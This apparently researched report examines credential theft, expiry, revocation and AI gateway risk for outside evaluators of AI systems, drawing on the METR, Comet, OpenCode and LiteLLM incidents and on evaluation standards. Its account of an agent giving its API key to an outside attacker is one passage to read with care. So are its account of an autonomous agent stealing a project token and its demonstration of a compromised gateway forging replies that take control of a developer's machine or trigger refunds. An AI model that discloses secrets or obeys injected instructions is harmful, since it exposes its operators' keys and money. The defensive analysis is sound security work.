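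Transluce can partly address this problem by taking disputes over access or redactions to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report, including material withheld from the public. It is meant to be independent of the executives whose decisions it reviews, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

Evaluators may also hold back without being asked, because they depend on the developer to invite them back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that how they drafted, edited and redacted the report was influenced partly by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

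## Whether expiry and revocation limit the damage from a stolen credential

If evaluators get deeper and longer access, their credentials become more valuable to thieves, and it matters more whether the limits on those credentials work. The case for brief, narrow and revocable access rests mostly on reasoning about what a thief could do, but several thefts in 2026 provide evidence from real cases. METR has published an unusually full account of one of them.

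### Three weeks with METR's key

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a machine they had personally rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the agents' control page on the internet, behind a Google login. The page was "vibe-coded", or written by an AI tool, and had a flaw that made it fail open, so it let everyone in when the login check stopped working. For several days, anyone who found the address could give the agents instructions.

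METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for the API key it used to call a model, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the machine without going through the web page. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model time. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no money.

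METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner. It often runs very large evaluations, and its staff were used to odd error messages about rate limits, many of which meant nothing. Its usage dashboard didn't show every user when the developer was rejecting requests. And METR wasn't paying, so it had no bill or exhausted budget to alert it. The developer offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

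Eventually METR realised that the extra usage didn't come from any evaluation, and traced it to the researcher's machine. It cut off all of the researcher's access, shut the machine down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. The security consultancy Calif confirmed METR's findings, and the investigation found no compromise beyond the one key.

The theft did so little other harm because of how METR divides up its information:

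| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Results and transcripts that METR has released | None |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys for public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results from private models, models' hidden reasoning | Keys for unreleased models, for hidden reasoning or for models without their usual safeguards |
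| 4. Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

The stolen key was in category 2 and gave the thief free use of models that anyone can pay to use. The researcher had no access to categories 3 or 4, so the thief couldn't find a more dangerous key on the same machine. If the key had opened a model without safeguards, a sum in dollars would be a poor measure of the harm, because a thief might need only an hour to get help with a cyberattack.

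Narrow scope therefore worked in March, although it depends on people putting data in the right category. In May, METR discovered that it had accidentally loaded some category 3 data into a database meant for category 2. A bug in a public web page could have let outsiders read that data. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers were probing METR's systems around that time and had accessed the same page, but METR believes they never found the bug.

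METR's response to the probing also shows that withdrawing access doesn't fix the underlying flaw. After a tip-off, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data. This gave it time to investigate, but a few days later it put the faulty page back online, still unaware of the bug.

### What a shorter lifetime would have saved

Spread evenly over 21 days, $600,000 comes to about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour. At that rate, different limits would have produced very different losses at METR:

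| Limit on the stolen credential | Longest use by the thief | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in March | 21 days | $600,000 |
| Expiry after two weeks | 14 days | $400,000 |
| No expiry, but a daily check of usage against planned evaluations | About a day | $28,600 |
| A $1,000 daily spending cap | 21 days | $21,000 |
| A 12-hour token that the thief can't renew | 12 hours | $14,300 |
| A one-hour token that the thief can't renew | One hour | $1,190 |
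| A one-hour token that the thief can renew | 21 days | $600,000 |

A one-hour token might not have limited METR's loss much, because the attacker could also log in to the machine. A machine that runs agents unattended usually has to renew its own tokens, and anyone logged in to it could have done the same or copied each new token as it arrived. METR doesn't report how long the attacker's login worked, but it found the machine only after noticing the usage, so the login may have lasted the full three weeks. If the attacker had only copied the token, a one-hour expiry would have cut the loss by 99.8%.

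The thief's steady access to the machine makes the renewal method more important than the token lifetime. A daily check with a hardware key would have limited the loss to about $28,600, but the agents would have stopped whenever the researcher took a day off. Another method is to issue a credential for one planned evaluation and refuse to renew it after the evaluation ends. A thief could still use it before then, but any request after the end date would be an obvious sign of theft, even at an organisation where heavy usage is normal.

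The hourly figure is an average, and the thief may have spent far more on some days than on others. If so, a one-hour token stolen at the wrong moment would have cost more than $1,190. A second theft gives a similar rate, however. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes three developers in Mexico who say that somebody ran up $82,000 in charges on their Google key over 48 hours on February 11 and 12. That is about $1,700 an hour. The total was about 455 times what the developers normally spent in a month, so unlike METR they had no heavy traffic of their own to hide the theft. They were still billed $82,000, because someone who can stop unusual spending has to notice it first. At the time of the report, Google hadn't offered to reduce the bill.

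### When one credential leads to another

Companies use Comet's platform, Opik, to test and monitor AI applications. The shop could use it to have a second model check whether the support agent follows the refund policy. Opik needs a key for that second model, so a testing platform can end up storing many companies' provider keys.

*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts Comet's disclosure that an intruder entered some of its internal test workspaces between October 24 and 26, 2026. The intruder used an ordinary user key from an account that was no longer in use. The account had no administrator rights and couldn't open any customer's workspace. Its scope was narrow by most definitions, yet the intruder took 29 of Comet's own OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

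Comet hasn't explained exactly how the intruder extracted the keys, but Brinsa infers the method from the repair. Opik hides a saved key from users but keeps using it to send requests to the web address saved with it. Someone who changed that address to their own server and left the saved key in place would receive the key with the next request. Opik now makes users enter the key again whenever they change the address. METR's proxy guards against the same trick by listing the servers that may receive each key.

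The intruder's apparent route shows why a list of permissions can mislead. At Comet, permission to "edit provider settings" in effect let its holder read the keys, which its name doesn't suggest. Langfuse, a rival open-source platform, had the same weakness. Rapid7 describes how a user with the low-ranking "member" role could redirect a saved connection and collect the key, until Langfuse fixed the flaw in version 3.167.0. To know a credential's true scope, an organisation has to consider what someone could obtain with it as well as what it directly allows.

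Expiry would probably have helped at the first step. If Comet had cancelled keys unused for, say, 90 days, the idle account's key might have stopped working by October, although the disclosure doesn't establish how long the account had been idle or when the key leaked. After that, the original key's lifetime hardly mattered, because the intruder had 29 other keys and had created new accounts. Comet had to revoke the keys, remove the idle account from every workspace and examine the logs of each account the intruder had created.

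An experiment by the security researcher HD Moore, summarised in UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, suggests that such behaviour is common. Moore sent nearly two million requests to AI services and hid decoy secrets in them, including AWS keys. He sent each secret to one provider in one request, so its later use would reveal where it had leaked. He found signs of compromise at at least three hosting companies, where attackers had collected hundreds of the AWS keys. The attackers looked for stored files and further secrets, tried to switch on AI models, and added their own IAM users, which are accounts inside an AWS customer's system with their own credentials. Such an account can keep working after the owner cancels the stolen key.

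A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen credential only if the thief can't use it to create or collect another before it expires, and a script can do that in seconds. The attackers in Moore's experiment and at Comet used a first credential to get others that could outlast it. METR's attacker started with no credential, but used a few days of open access to a web page to steal a key and get a login to the machine. The attackers who poisoned a LiteLLM release in October started from one key, which the project had flagged for revocation in May but never revoked.

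For the shop, this means a tester's credential shouldn't be able to create accounts, issue keys or change where the system sends its secrets. Testers may object that a real attacker would try those things. The shop can let them try against a decoy key with no value. If the decoy turns up on the testers' server, they have demonstrated the flaw, and nobody has to replace a real key.

### How quickly thieves and defenders move

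Some of Moore's AWS keys were in use within hours of the request that contained them. Thieves were testing AWS credentials stolen in the LiteLLM attack within about four and a half hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). If a delay of several hours is typical, most one-hour tokens that thieves collect in bulk will have expired before anyone tries them. Expiry would then prevent many abuses altogether rather than just limit the damage from each one.

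But thieves can take hours to use stolen secrets because so many of them keep working. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a project that deals with tens of thousands of keys exposed on the internet, often with no expiry date. Okta studied the criminal trade in API keys and session tokens for AI accounts, which malware collects from infected computers. A session token proves that someone has already signed in, so a thief can often reuse it and skip the login. If most credentials lasted an hour, thieves would have good reason to use each one as soon as they got it. The METR attacker, who was dealing with the agent directly, could have used a stolen credential immediately anyway.

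Defenders are usually slower, partly because the person who notices a theft often can't stop it. Comet learned of its breach from an AI provider, even though its own product monitors AI systems. Trend Micro (2026) examined a breach at Vercel, a web hosting company, and highlighted a reported warning about a leaked credential before the breach was disclosed. It considers the delay between detecting a theft and notifying those affected a critical risk. Model companies are well placed to notice a theft first because they can see unusual usage. The shop should therefore give its model company a contact who will read warnings even at the weekend.

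In May, intruders got into an AWS account belonging to Braintrust, which sells a platform for evaluating AI applications. Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* reports that Braintrust discovered suspicious activity on May 4, locked the account immediately and told its customers the next day. Locking the account quickly could not recover anything the intruders had already copied. According to SecurityWeek, the account had probably given them access to customers' keys for AI models. Braintrust could only advise every customer to replace those keys through the companies that had issued them. It knew of at least one affected customer, and three others had reported suspicious jumps in usage.

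Many of the keys at risk were organisation-level keys, which are valid for a customer's whole account with a model company. A customer who had given Braintrust a separate key, limited to one project and with a spending limit, would have had less to lose and less to replace. The customers' exposure also depended on how quickly they replaced their keys. If a customer was on holiday that week, a thief could still have held a working key long after Braintrust had contained the breach on its side.

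OpenCode, which makes software for writing code with AI agents, had a similar breach on October 16. Its Console service stored teams' provider keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the intruders entered an old system that OpenCode was about to retire, and that OpenCode emailed affected users and informed the model companies the next day. Some users had already begun to see charges. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users* mentions losses of hundreds of dollars, with several people reporting more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed were compromised, and OpenAI returned credits.

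A loss of $1,000 is about what METR's thief used in an hour. OpenCode's faster warning must have helped keep the loss smaller, but there are other possible reasons for the difference. The OpenCode thieves had many keys to choose from, and an individual developer's account may have a much lower usage limit than an account set up for large evaluations. These causes can't be separated without data on the hourly spending on each key.

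Cypress, which makes software for testing websites, provides a clearer comparison because the same incident involved both long-lived and short-lived credentials. Cypress (2026) advised customers to check their logs for unauthorised access from July 31, a week before its first notice on August 7. Customers who had written a long-lived access token into their settings needed to replace it. Those whose systems generated a short-lived token for each run didn't need to replace anything, since the tokens had already expired. Expiry ended the exposure without anyone having to detect a theft, read the notice or revoke a token. A thief could still have used a short-lived token while it was valid, so customers also needed to check their logs.

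How long a credential keeps working after it is cancelled is harder to establish. METR writes that it revoked access "immediately" once it had found the machine, and Comet lists revoked keys among its repairs, but neither gives the time of the first refused request. A self-contained token can keep working for an hour after it is cancelled, and a system like AuthHero can report success without revoking anything. The security firm Safeguard, whose advice Infosecurity Magazine reproduces, tells OpenCode's users to try each old key after revoking it and make sure they get an authentication error. Brinsa suggests that, before buying a testing platform, customers remove a test user and see how long that user's key still opens the workspace. The shop could time this with a spare test account on the first morning of an engagement.

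### What revocation costs

Revoking a credential takes a few seconds, but replacing everything that depends on it can take days. After intruders entered its internal systems in May, Composio (2026), which connects AI agents to other software, deleted all API keys created before 11 p.m. Pacific time on May 22. It deleted them 24 hours after that cutoff, and users who hadn't made a new key by then lost service until they did.

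Composio waited 24 hours before deleting the keys. Deleting them at once would have cut off any thief a day earlier, but it would have broken every customer's system without notice. Every owner of a stolen credential faces the same choice. Safeguard advises OpenCode's users to take the less disruptive approach and create new keys before revoking the old ones. At METR's average rate, each hour of overlap would cost $1,190, which may be reasonable for a business with thousands of customers who depend on the key. An outside tester's credential rarely supports anything so important, so the shop can revoke it immediately without notice, provided that the live agent doesn't use the same key.

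Brinsa warns about that last condition. If an evaluation tool shares a key with the application it evaluates, revoking the key can stop both, and no one may notice that the evaluation has stopped. Suppose the shop uses Opik to check the agent's refunds every night, and someone revokes the key on a Tuesday. If the dashboard reports only failures, it will show none on Wednesday because the check didn't run. Brinsa recommends asking the vendor to show when the last successful evaluation ran.

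Outside testers are more likely than most users to have their credentials revoked by mistake, because honest testing looks like abuse. Testers send attacks in bulk, run up large bills and cause strings of errors. Suppose a model company gives 100 outside testers access, and thieves steal one key a year. An automatic alarm catches 95% of thefts, but each week it wrongly flags 2% of the honest testers. The company would get 104 false alarms a year and about one real theft alarm.

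If every alarm locked the tester out for a week during an appeal, testers would lose a combined 104 weeks of work a year. For a security firm with a ten-day engagement, one lockout would take up half the test. If each alarm instead paused the credential for an hour while someone phoned the tester, the combined loss would be 104 hours a year. The pause would stop a thief just as quickly, but it requires a control that is easy to reverse and someone at each end who can be reached by phone.

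A pause also affects how sensitive an alarm should be. A company can use an alarm that fires after one strange evening if a false alarm wastes only an hour. If it wastes a week, staff will tend to wait for more evidence, and at METR the evidence took three weeks to become convincing. METR has since set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys, added spending alerts where the provider allows them, and shortened the lives of its credentials. It has also worked to remove uninformative alerts, which may matter as much as adding new ones.

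### The thefts that nobody reports

All of these cases became public because something went wrong and someone noticed. When expiry works best, it leaves almost no record. If a thief copies a one-hour token and tries it the next morning, the server refuses it, and the owner may never learn of the theft. The worst failures may also go unnoticed, since a careful thief who took only a few transcripts through a narrow credential would cause no spike in usage.

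METR also chose to publish its account, about five months after the theft. An evaluator that suffered the same loss and kept quiet would look safer than METR does. The known cases show how permanent keys sometimes lead to large losses, but they don't show what share of permanent keys, or of one-hour tokens, thieves abuse. They therefore can't establish how much safer one-hour tokens are.

Model companies could supply much of the missing data, because they issue the provider keys and can see every request made with them. For each reported theft, they would need to record what the key allowed, how much the thief spent, and the times of issue, scheduled expiry, first use by the thief, detection, revocation request, and first refusal by the server. They would also have to publish how many keys of each kind were in use, so that readers could compare theft rates. The figures should include refused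 attempts to use expired tokens, because in some of these cases expiry stopped a thief.

An experiment could produce an answer sooner. Moore has already shown that thieves will pick up decoy keys and that researchers can follow what happens next. Researchers could leave 1,000 decoys in the same kinds of places, 500 valid for an hour and 500 with no expiry date. If thieves used 200 of the permanent keys and 50 of the short-lived ones, expiry would have prevented three-quarters of the abuse. The researchers could then count how many of those 50 keys thieves had used to create a new account before the hour was up.

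## Whether a gateway lowers the risk or concentrates it

An attacker who targeted METR got about $600,000 worth of model time from one stolen API key. A gateway can keep such keys away from testers and their agents, but it has to store them all, so someone who breaks into the gateway may get every key.

NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* calls AI gateways "credential aggregation points". The firm, which sells penetration tests, argues that keeping all the keys in one place makes a gateway useful but also makes a break-in devastating. Trend Micro adds that attackers can steal AI keys without looking for them. The criminals who hit the LiteLLM gateway in March 2026 were targeting programmers' tools in general and got the keys incidentally.

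Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* concedes that the gateway can itself be the source of a breach, but still recommends installing one for reliability, since a gateway can switch to another model company when one goes down. That is a good reason for the shop to want a gateway, but it doesn't address NetSPI's objection.

### LiteLLM's two poisoned releases

The March attack began with Trivy, a free program that scans software for known flaws. According to SOCRadar, an autonomous agent stole a powerful access token from the Trivy project in late February. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced the affected credentials, but not all at once. A criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a poisoned version of the scanner on March 19. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, so the scanner could read the tokens LiteLLM used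 to publish on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. On March 24, TeamPCP used those tokens to publish two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from any machine that ran them.

The October attack began with LiteLLM's own mistake. As LiteLLM (2026) explains in its root cause analysis, on May 27 someone published a settings file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental tool that lets AI agents propose changes to code. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on October 10, which was 136 days after the file was published.

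The Agent Platform held a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and nobody had narrowed its scope, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. It also bypassed the extra identity check that GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens, then pointed the release system at a lookalike repository whose name differed by one hyphen.

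A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM points out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

An outside researcher reported the attack at 12:06 UTC on October 21, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). LiteLLM became aware of it nearly an hour later. Removing the Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the software, took longest because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them.

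| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Poisoned for 2 hours 34 minutes |
| Possible victims | 2,488 corporate domains | About 49,000 downloads |
| Confirmed harm | Genuine secrets from several organisations, no total | Stolen AWS keys in use, no total |

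The March figures come from an archive of 433,909 stolen files that the security firm Hudson Rock obtained and analysed. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that another firm, CloudSEK, counted nearly 2,500 organisations in a similar set of files. CloudSEK stressed that these were exposures, not confirmed breaches. An organisation's password can be in the archive without anyone having used it.

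An exposure can stay dangerous for a long time, though. One large American technology company told the researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had replaced all its exposed credentials. Its disclosure policy allowed him to try them, and almost every one still worked.

The October download count, which The Vanguard USA attributes to the security firm Wiz, is an even poorer measure of the number of victims, because one company's automated build system may download the same package many times a day. Wiz did see the attacker test stolen AWS keys and, in a few cases, then look through the victim's accounts.

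The October 23 root cause analysis found that, in the October attack, the owner's GitHub token came from the Agent Platform and the engineers' tokens came from the build system. This replaced LiteLLM's first theory, that the attacker had broken into one of LiteLLM's own gateways and found the tokens in the logs. Some early press reports, including Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, had relayed that theory. The attack is therefore evidence about the dangers of unrevoked keys, overly broad tokens and installing poisoned software, but not about an attacker reading a gateway's logs.

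The March archive is also weaker evidence about gateways than its size suggests. Hudson Rock traced the 2,488 domains from 118,829 dumps of build machines, which had installed LiteLLM as one component among many. Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected. Most of the identified victims therefore lost secrets left on build machines, which is closer to the problem a gateway is supposed to solve.

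### What else can go wrong inside a gateway

Poisoned software harms whoever installs it, even if no tester or employee does anything wrong. The October version ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, whether or not anyone used LiteLLM. On a gateway, it also tried to copy the stored provider keys from the database. The researchers who analyzed the malware caution that this shows what the attacker wanted but doesn't prove that the attempt worked on any particular gateway.

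A gateway can also have flaws that someone with an ordinary account can exploit. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes several that together let a low-privilege user become the administrator and run programs on the gateway's server. They scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Obsidian reported them on February 19, and LiteLLM released the last of the fixes on April 25. An outside tester with a normal user account on the shop's gateway could have done this, and so could anyone who stole the tester's login.

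The new administrator could take every provider key and read every conversation, but Obsidian was more worried that the administrator could change the model's replies. Anyone who controls the gateway can do this, because it sits between the agent and the model. In Obsidian's demonstration, a developer typed "hello" to a coding agent, and the compromised gateway sent back a forged instruction that gave the researchers control of the developer's computer. At the shop, an attacker could forge a reply telling the agent to refund £100 to anyone who asked. A spending cap at the model company wouldn't prevent this, because the money would leave through the refund service.

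Obsidian found these flaws through research, so they show how much a break-in could yield, not how often one happens.

The third kind of failure can happen without an attacker. On March 18 LiteLLM reported that its logs could contain API keys in plain text. LiteLLM traces the problem to guardrails, which are customers' own checks on messages. If a guardrail returned the whole request instead of just its verdict, the gateway stored all of it, including the sender's key. Anyone with access to a connected monitoring system could see the keys, as could administrators with access to the spending logs. LiteLLM lists the duration of the problem as unknown.

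In the shop's case, that line would normally contain tester A's virtual key, because the gateway adds the provider key later. A dishonest administrator could then use the virtual key to send attacks that the logs would attribute to tester A.

Logged replies can be risky too. During its October investigation, LiteLLM noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in the text that passes through the gateway. This did not explain the attack, but an organization that stores full conversations may be storing such tokens.

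### The keys in a service nobody needed

OpenCode's Console uses a team's provider keys on behalf of members who never see them, much as a security gateway would, though it isn't sold as one. In October, intruders entered an old system that still held customers' keys, although OpenCode was about to shut it down.

OpenCode says the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées* notes that OpenCode hasn't disclosed how many accounts or keys that represents, how the intruders got in or how long they stayed. OpenCode linked the theft to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation takes a huge number of requests, which would make a store of many keys especially attractive. But according to UA.News, some specialists doubt this explanation because nobody has shown that the thieves used the keys for distillation.

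This is better evidence for NetSPI's argument than either LiteLLM attack. The keys were in one place, a single break-in exposed many customers, and some were soon billed for usage that wasn't theirs.

Deleting a key from a central store such as Console doesn't disable it at the model company, so a thief who has already copied it can keep spending. When the shop retires a gateway, it should revoke the provider keys with the companies that issued them and then switch off the server.

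### The same keys without a gateway

Defenders of gateways can reply that the keys have to be stored somewhere. At METR, the stolen key was in one researcher's agent, and the thief did not have to break into a gateway to get it. Without a central store, copies of keys collect in settings files, on laptops and in build systems, and their owner may lose track of them.

The advice to OpenCode's customers shows how much work that can cause. Infosecurity Magazine reproduces steps that include finding every key that any administrator ever added to the workspace, then replacing each one in build systems, live applications, settings files and colleagues' computers. The company that assured Beaumont it had replaced its credentials may have missed some copies, though he doesn't explain why the credentials still worked.

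A central store doesn't guarantee prompt revocation either, because somebody still has to check that each key due for revocation has been revoked. LiteLLM knew which master key it had exposed and needed to revoke, but left it working for months.

Suppose the security firm runs three copies of the support agent on its own machines, two for human testers and one for the automated tool. Each copy can call either of two model companies, in case one is down. The shop can give the firm six provider keys, or it can give the firm three virtual keys while its existing gateway holds the two provider keys that the live agent already uses.

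| | Provider keys spread among the testers | Provider keys in the shop's existing gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Keys on the firm's machines | Six provider keys | Three virtual keys |
| Shutting out one tester | Disable two keys at two companies | Block one virtual key |
| What the shop can log | Each key's usage, on two companies' dashboards | Each tester's requests in one place, with the text if needed |
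| Worst single break-in | One tester's two keys and test conversations | Both live keys, customers' conversations and control over the agent's replies |
| Recovering from it | Disable two keys and check the bills | Rebuild the gateway and replace its passwords, both provider keys and all virtual keys |

The gateway makes the common, small emergency easier to handle and the rare, large one much worse. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely each is. Let *p* be the chance that thieves break into any one tester's machine during the engagement, and *g* the chance that they break into the gateway. A thief who gets one tester's provider keys spends *L* before someone stops it, a thief with a virtual key spends *V*, and a thief in the gateway spends *G*. With three testing machines, the gateway lowers the expected loss if:

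*g* × *G* < 3 × *p* × (*L* − *V*)

Suppose *L* is £5,000, because the testers' provider keys have no cap, and *V* is £500, because the virtual keys are capped. If a thief in the gateway could run up £27,000 on the live agent's keys, the gateway would be worth having only if it were less than half as likely to be broken into as one tester's machine. That may be true of a well-run gateway, but nobody has published figures that show it.

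The result also depends on the gap between *L* and *V*. If the model companies can cap the testers' provider keys at £500 too, the gap disappears, and on this measure the gateway can only add risk. The shop might still want a gateway for the logs and quicker revocation. The formula includes only money spent on models, so it leaves out stolen conversations and forged replies, which are both reasons against a gateway that serves customers as well as testers.

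### Measures that change the balance

The shop could set up a separate gateway for the test, with its own provider keys and no customer traffic. If those keys had a combined cap of £1,500, the gateway would lower the expected loss even if it were up to nine times as likely to be broken into as a tester's machine. A tester who exploited a flaw like the ones Obsidian found would get only test keys and test conversations, and could forge replies only to the copies. The shop would have to keep a second server updated during the test and delete it afterwards, to avoid leaving behind an old system like OpenCode's.

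The cap has to be set at the model company, because anyone who becomes the gateway's administrator can raise the gateway's own limits. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the testing firm BreachLock, also recommends a cap set by the provider, along with a separate key for each project, in Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). METR found that not every company offers such a cap.

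If the shop rents its model through a cloud service that issues temporary credentials, such as AWS, the gateway could replace its stored provider keys with tokens that it renews every hour or so. These tokens would have expired before the October attacker, who took hours to start testing stolen AWS keys, could use them, and before anyone opened the March archive in August. Okta, which sells a service for this, also suggests binding each token to its holder. Neither measure stops malware still running on the gateway.

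Redacted logs leave out keys and anything that looks like one. Redaction would have prevented the March exposure only if it had covered the guardrail's response, where keys don't usually appear. It should also cover the model's replies, given what LiteLLM noticed about Claude Code. But redaction adds code that can fail. In August LiteLLM applied a function that masks credentials to another kind of record, and the records roughly doubled in size with every retry of a failed request. When one customer's model provider and a supporting database both failed in September, the customer's gateways ran out of memory and crashed dozens of times.

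With pinned software, the shop installs one exact version and changes it only deliberately. Pinning is the only measure here that would have kept out both poisoned releases, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) credits it with protecting users of its Docker image in March. The pin has to name a version number, because in October the Docker labels "latest" and "main-stable" both led to the malware. Checking LiteLLM's digital signature wouldn't have helped, since its own release system had signed the poisoned version.

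Many users already seem to pin LiteLLM to a specific version. It gets about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in the time the October version was on PyPI. If downloads ran at their usual rate during that time, the 49,000 downloads of the poisoned version were about a fifth of the total, and most of the rest were probably for older versions.

A shop that pins a version also keeps that version's flaws. In March LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. A shop that did so and then never upgraded would have avoided the malware but kept the flaws Obsidian found. It would also have kept a flaw in how the gateway checks API keys, which LiteLLM fixed in version 1.83.7.

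A short delay before installing new releases avoids most of this risk. The poisoned versions were all gone within three hours, so waiting a day would have avoided both attacks. Waiting is riskier when a release fixes a serious flaw, because attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. In October, LiteLLM (2026) promised to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them, and the private service opened on November 12.

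| Measure | Poisoned release | User becomes administrator | Keys in logs | Old service still holds keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test gateway | Exposes only test keys, if the live gateway stays clean | Exposes only test keys and conversations | Exposes only test keys | Adds a service to retire |
| Capped provider keys | Limits the bill | Limits the bill | Limits the bill if a provider key leaks | Limits the bill |
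| Temporary upstream credentials | Stolen copies expire | Stolen copies expire, but the intruder can get more | Logged provider tokens expire | Prevents it, if renewal stops |
| Redacted logs | No effect | Hides keys in old logs only | Prevents it, if redaction covers every record | No effect |
| Pinned software | Prevents it | May prolong the flaw | May prolong the flaw | No effect |

### Evidence that would settle the question

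The disagreement depends on the values of *g* and *p*, and the incidents of 2026 don't establish either one. Nobody has published how many gateways were running in March or October, how many of them lost their stored keys, or how many testers hold provider keys directly.

Hudson Rock could answer part of the question from its existing archive by separating the dumps that contain a gateway's stored keys from those that contain only a build machine's secrets. Model companies could add to their theft records whether a stolen key came from a gateway and how many other keys were stolen with it. If there were 20 direct thefts of one key each for every gateway theft of 50 keys, gateways would lose more keys in total. The next step would then be to compare how many keys each design protects.

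Gateway owners could store a decoy provider key beside the real ones. The decoy has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it would show that someone had copied the database. If LiteLLM's users had done this before October 21, they would have had a way to find out whether the malware that tried to read their stored keys had succeeded.

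## How much control practitioners treat as enough

Organisations have no data on theft rates, so they decide how much control is enough from written standards, contracts and each other's practices. The European Union's standard has more detail on what testers should get than on how their access should end.

### What the written standards ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, the makers of the most advanced models. The shop isn't one of them, because the chapter covers models rather than the applications built on them, but its model supplier might be.

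A company that signs the Code must normally bring in outside evaluators as well as run its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internals and a helpful-only version. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. This is a minimum for the evaluators' work and doesn't limit how long their credentials can last, so an account that closed after two weeks would usually close too soon.

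*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) uses the word "appropriate" for the depth of access, the time allowed and the security measures. Its glossary lets a company meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art or something newer, and defines best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as best. Evaluators who find the usual access too shallow are therefore challenging a standard that the companies set among themselves. The Code's opening principles soften this a little by recognising that companies will often need at least the state of the art.

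Evaluators must also have "appropriate" information security and agree to protect confidential information, but the Code doesn't list the measures they need. METR would probably have met this requirement in February 2026. It allowed only phishing-resistant logins, restricted most services to approved devices and had its security tested at least once a year. These controls contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor checks that an organisation has designed its controls suitably. They did not prevent the March theft from a machine that a researcher had personally rented.

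The Code comes closest to an expiry rule in its section on unreleased models. Companies must explicitly authorise each person and program that can reach such a model's parameters through an interface, require multi-factor login, and recheck the authorisations at least every six months. If a company does its check the day after an evaluator's account opens, and the evaluator finishes four weeks later, a forgotten account could stay open for another five months before the next check. The Code's appendices on evaluation and security don't set a credential lifetime, mention gateways or describe how to revoke access.

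They do restrict what a developer's gateway may record. A company must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluators' test runs without their express permission, so a gateway that kept the full text of every message would break this rule unless the evaluators had agreed. A summary log like METR's seems safer, though the Code doesn't distinguish between summaries and full text. The parties should agree on what the gateway may record before the test starts, because a developer that sees a suspicious burst of requests will want to read them immediately.

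AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives its full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" and dates version 1 to December 4, 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated. The access needed therefore depends on the evaluation. An evaluator measuring how often a model refuses a request may only need to send prompts, while one looking for a hidden backdoor may need access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies when each kind of access is necessary.

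Practitioners cite 2008 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for confidentiality agreements, engagement letters and rules of engagement, and NIST's 2020 security controls for accounts that disable themselves automatically. The 2008 guidance predates agents like the shop's by more than a decade. The shop's rules of engagement would also need to state whether testers may plant notes in the agent's memory and how many times the automated tool may repeat a successful attack.

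*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) applies NIST's controls to evaluators who work inside a developer. Its suggested terms include session limits, activity logs, alarms for unusual behaviour and a clause on revoking access, but these are optional and have no specific numbers. It also warns that a developer might restrict access after a review has started, and that too much control over evaluators' access or notes could undermine their independence.

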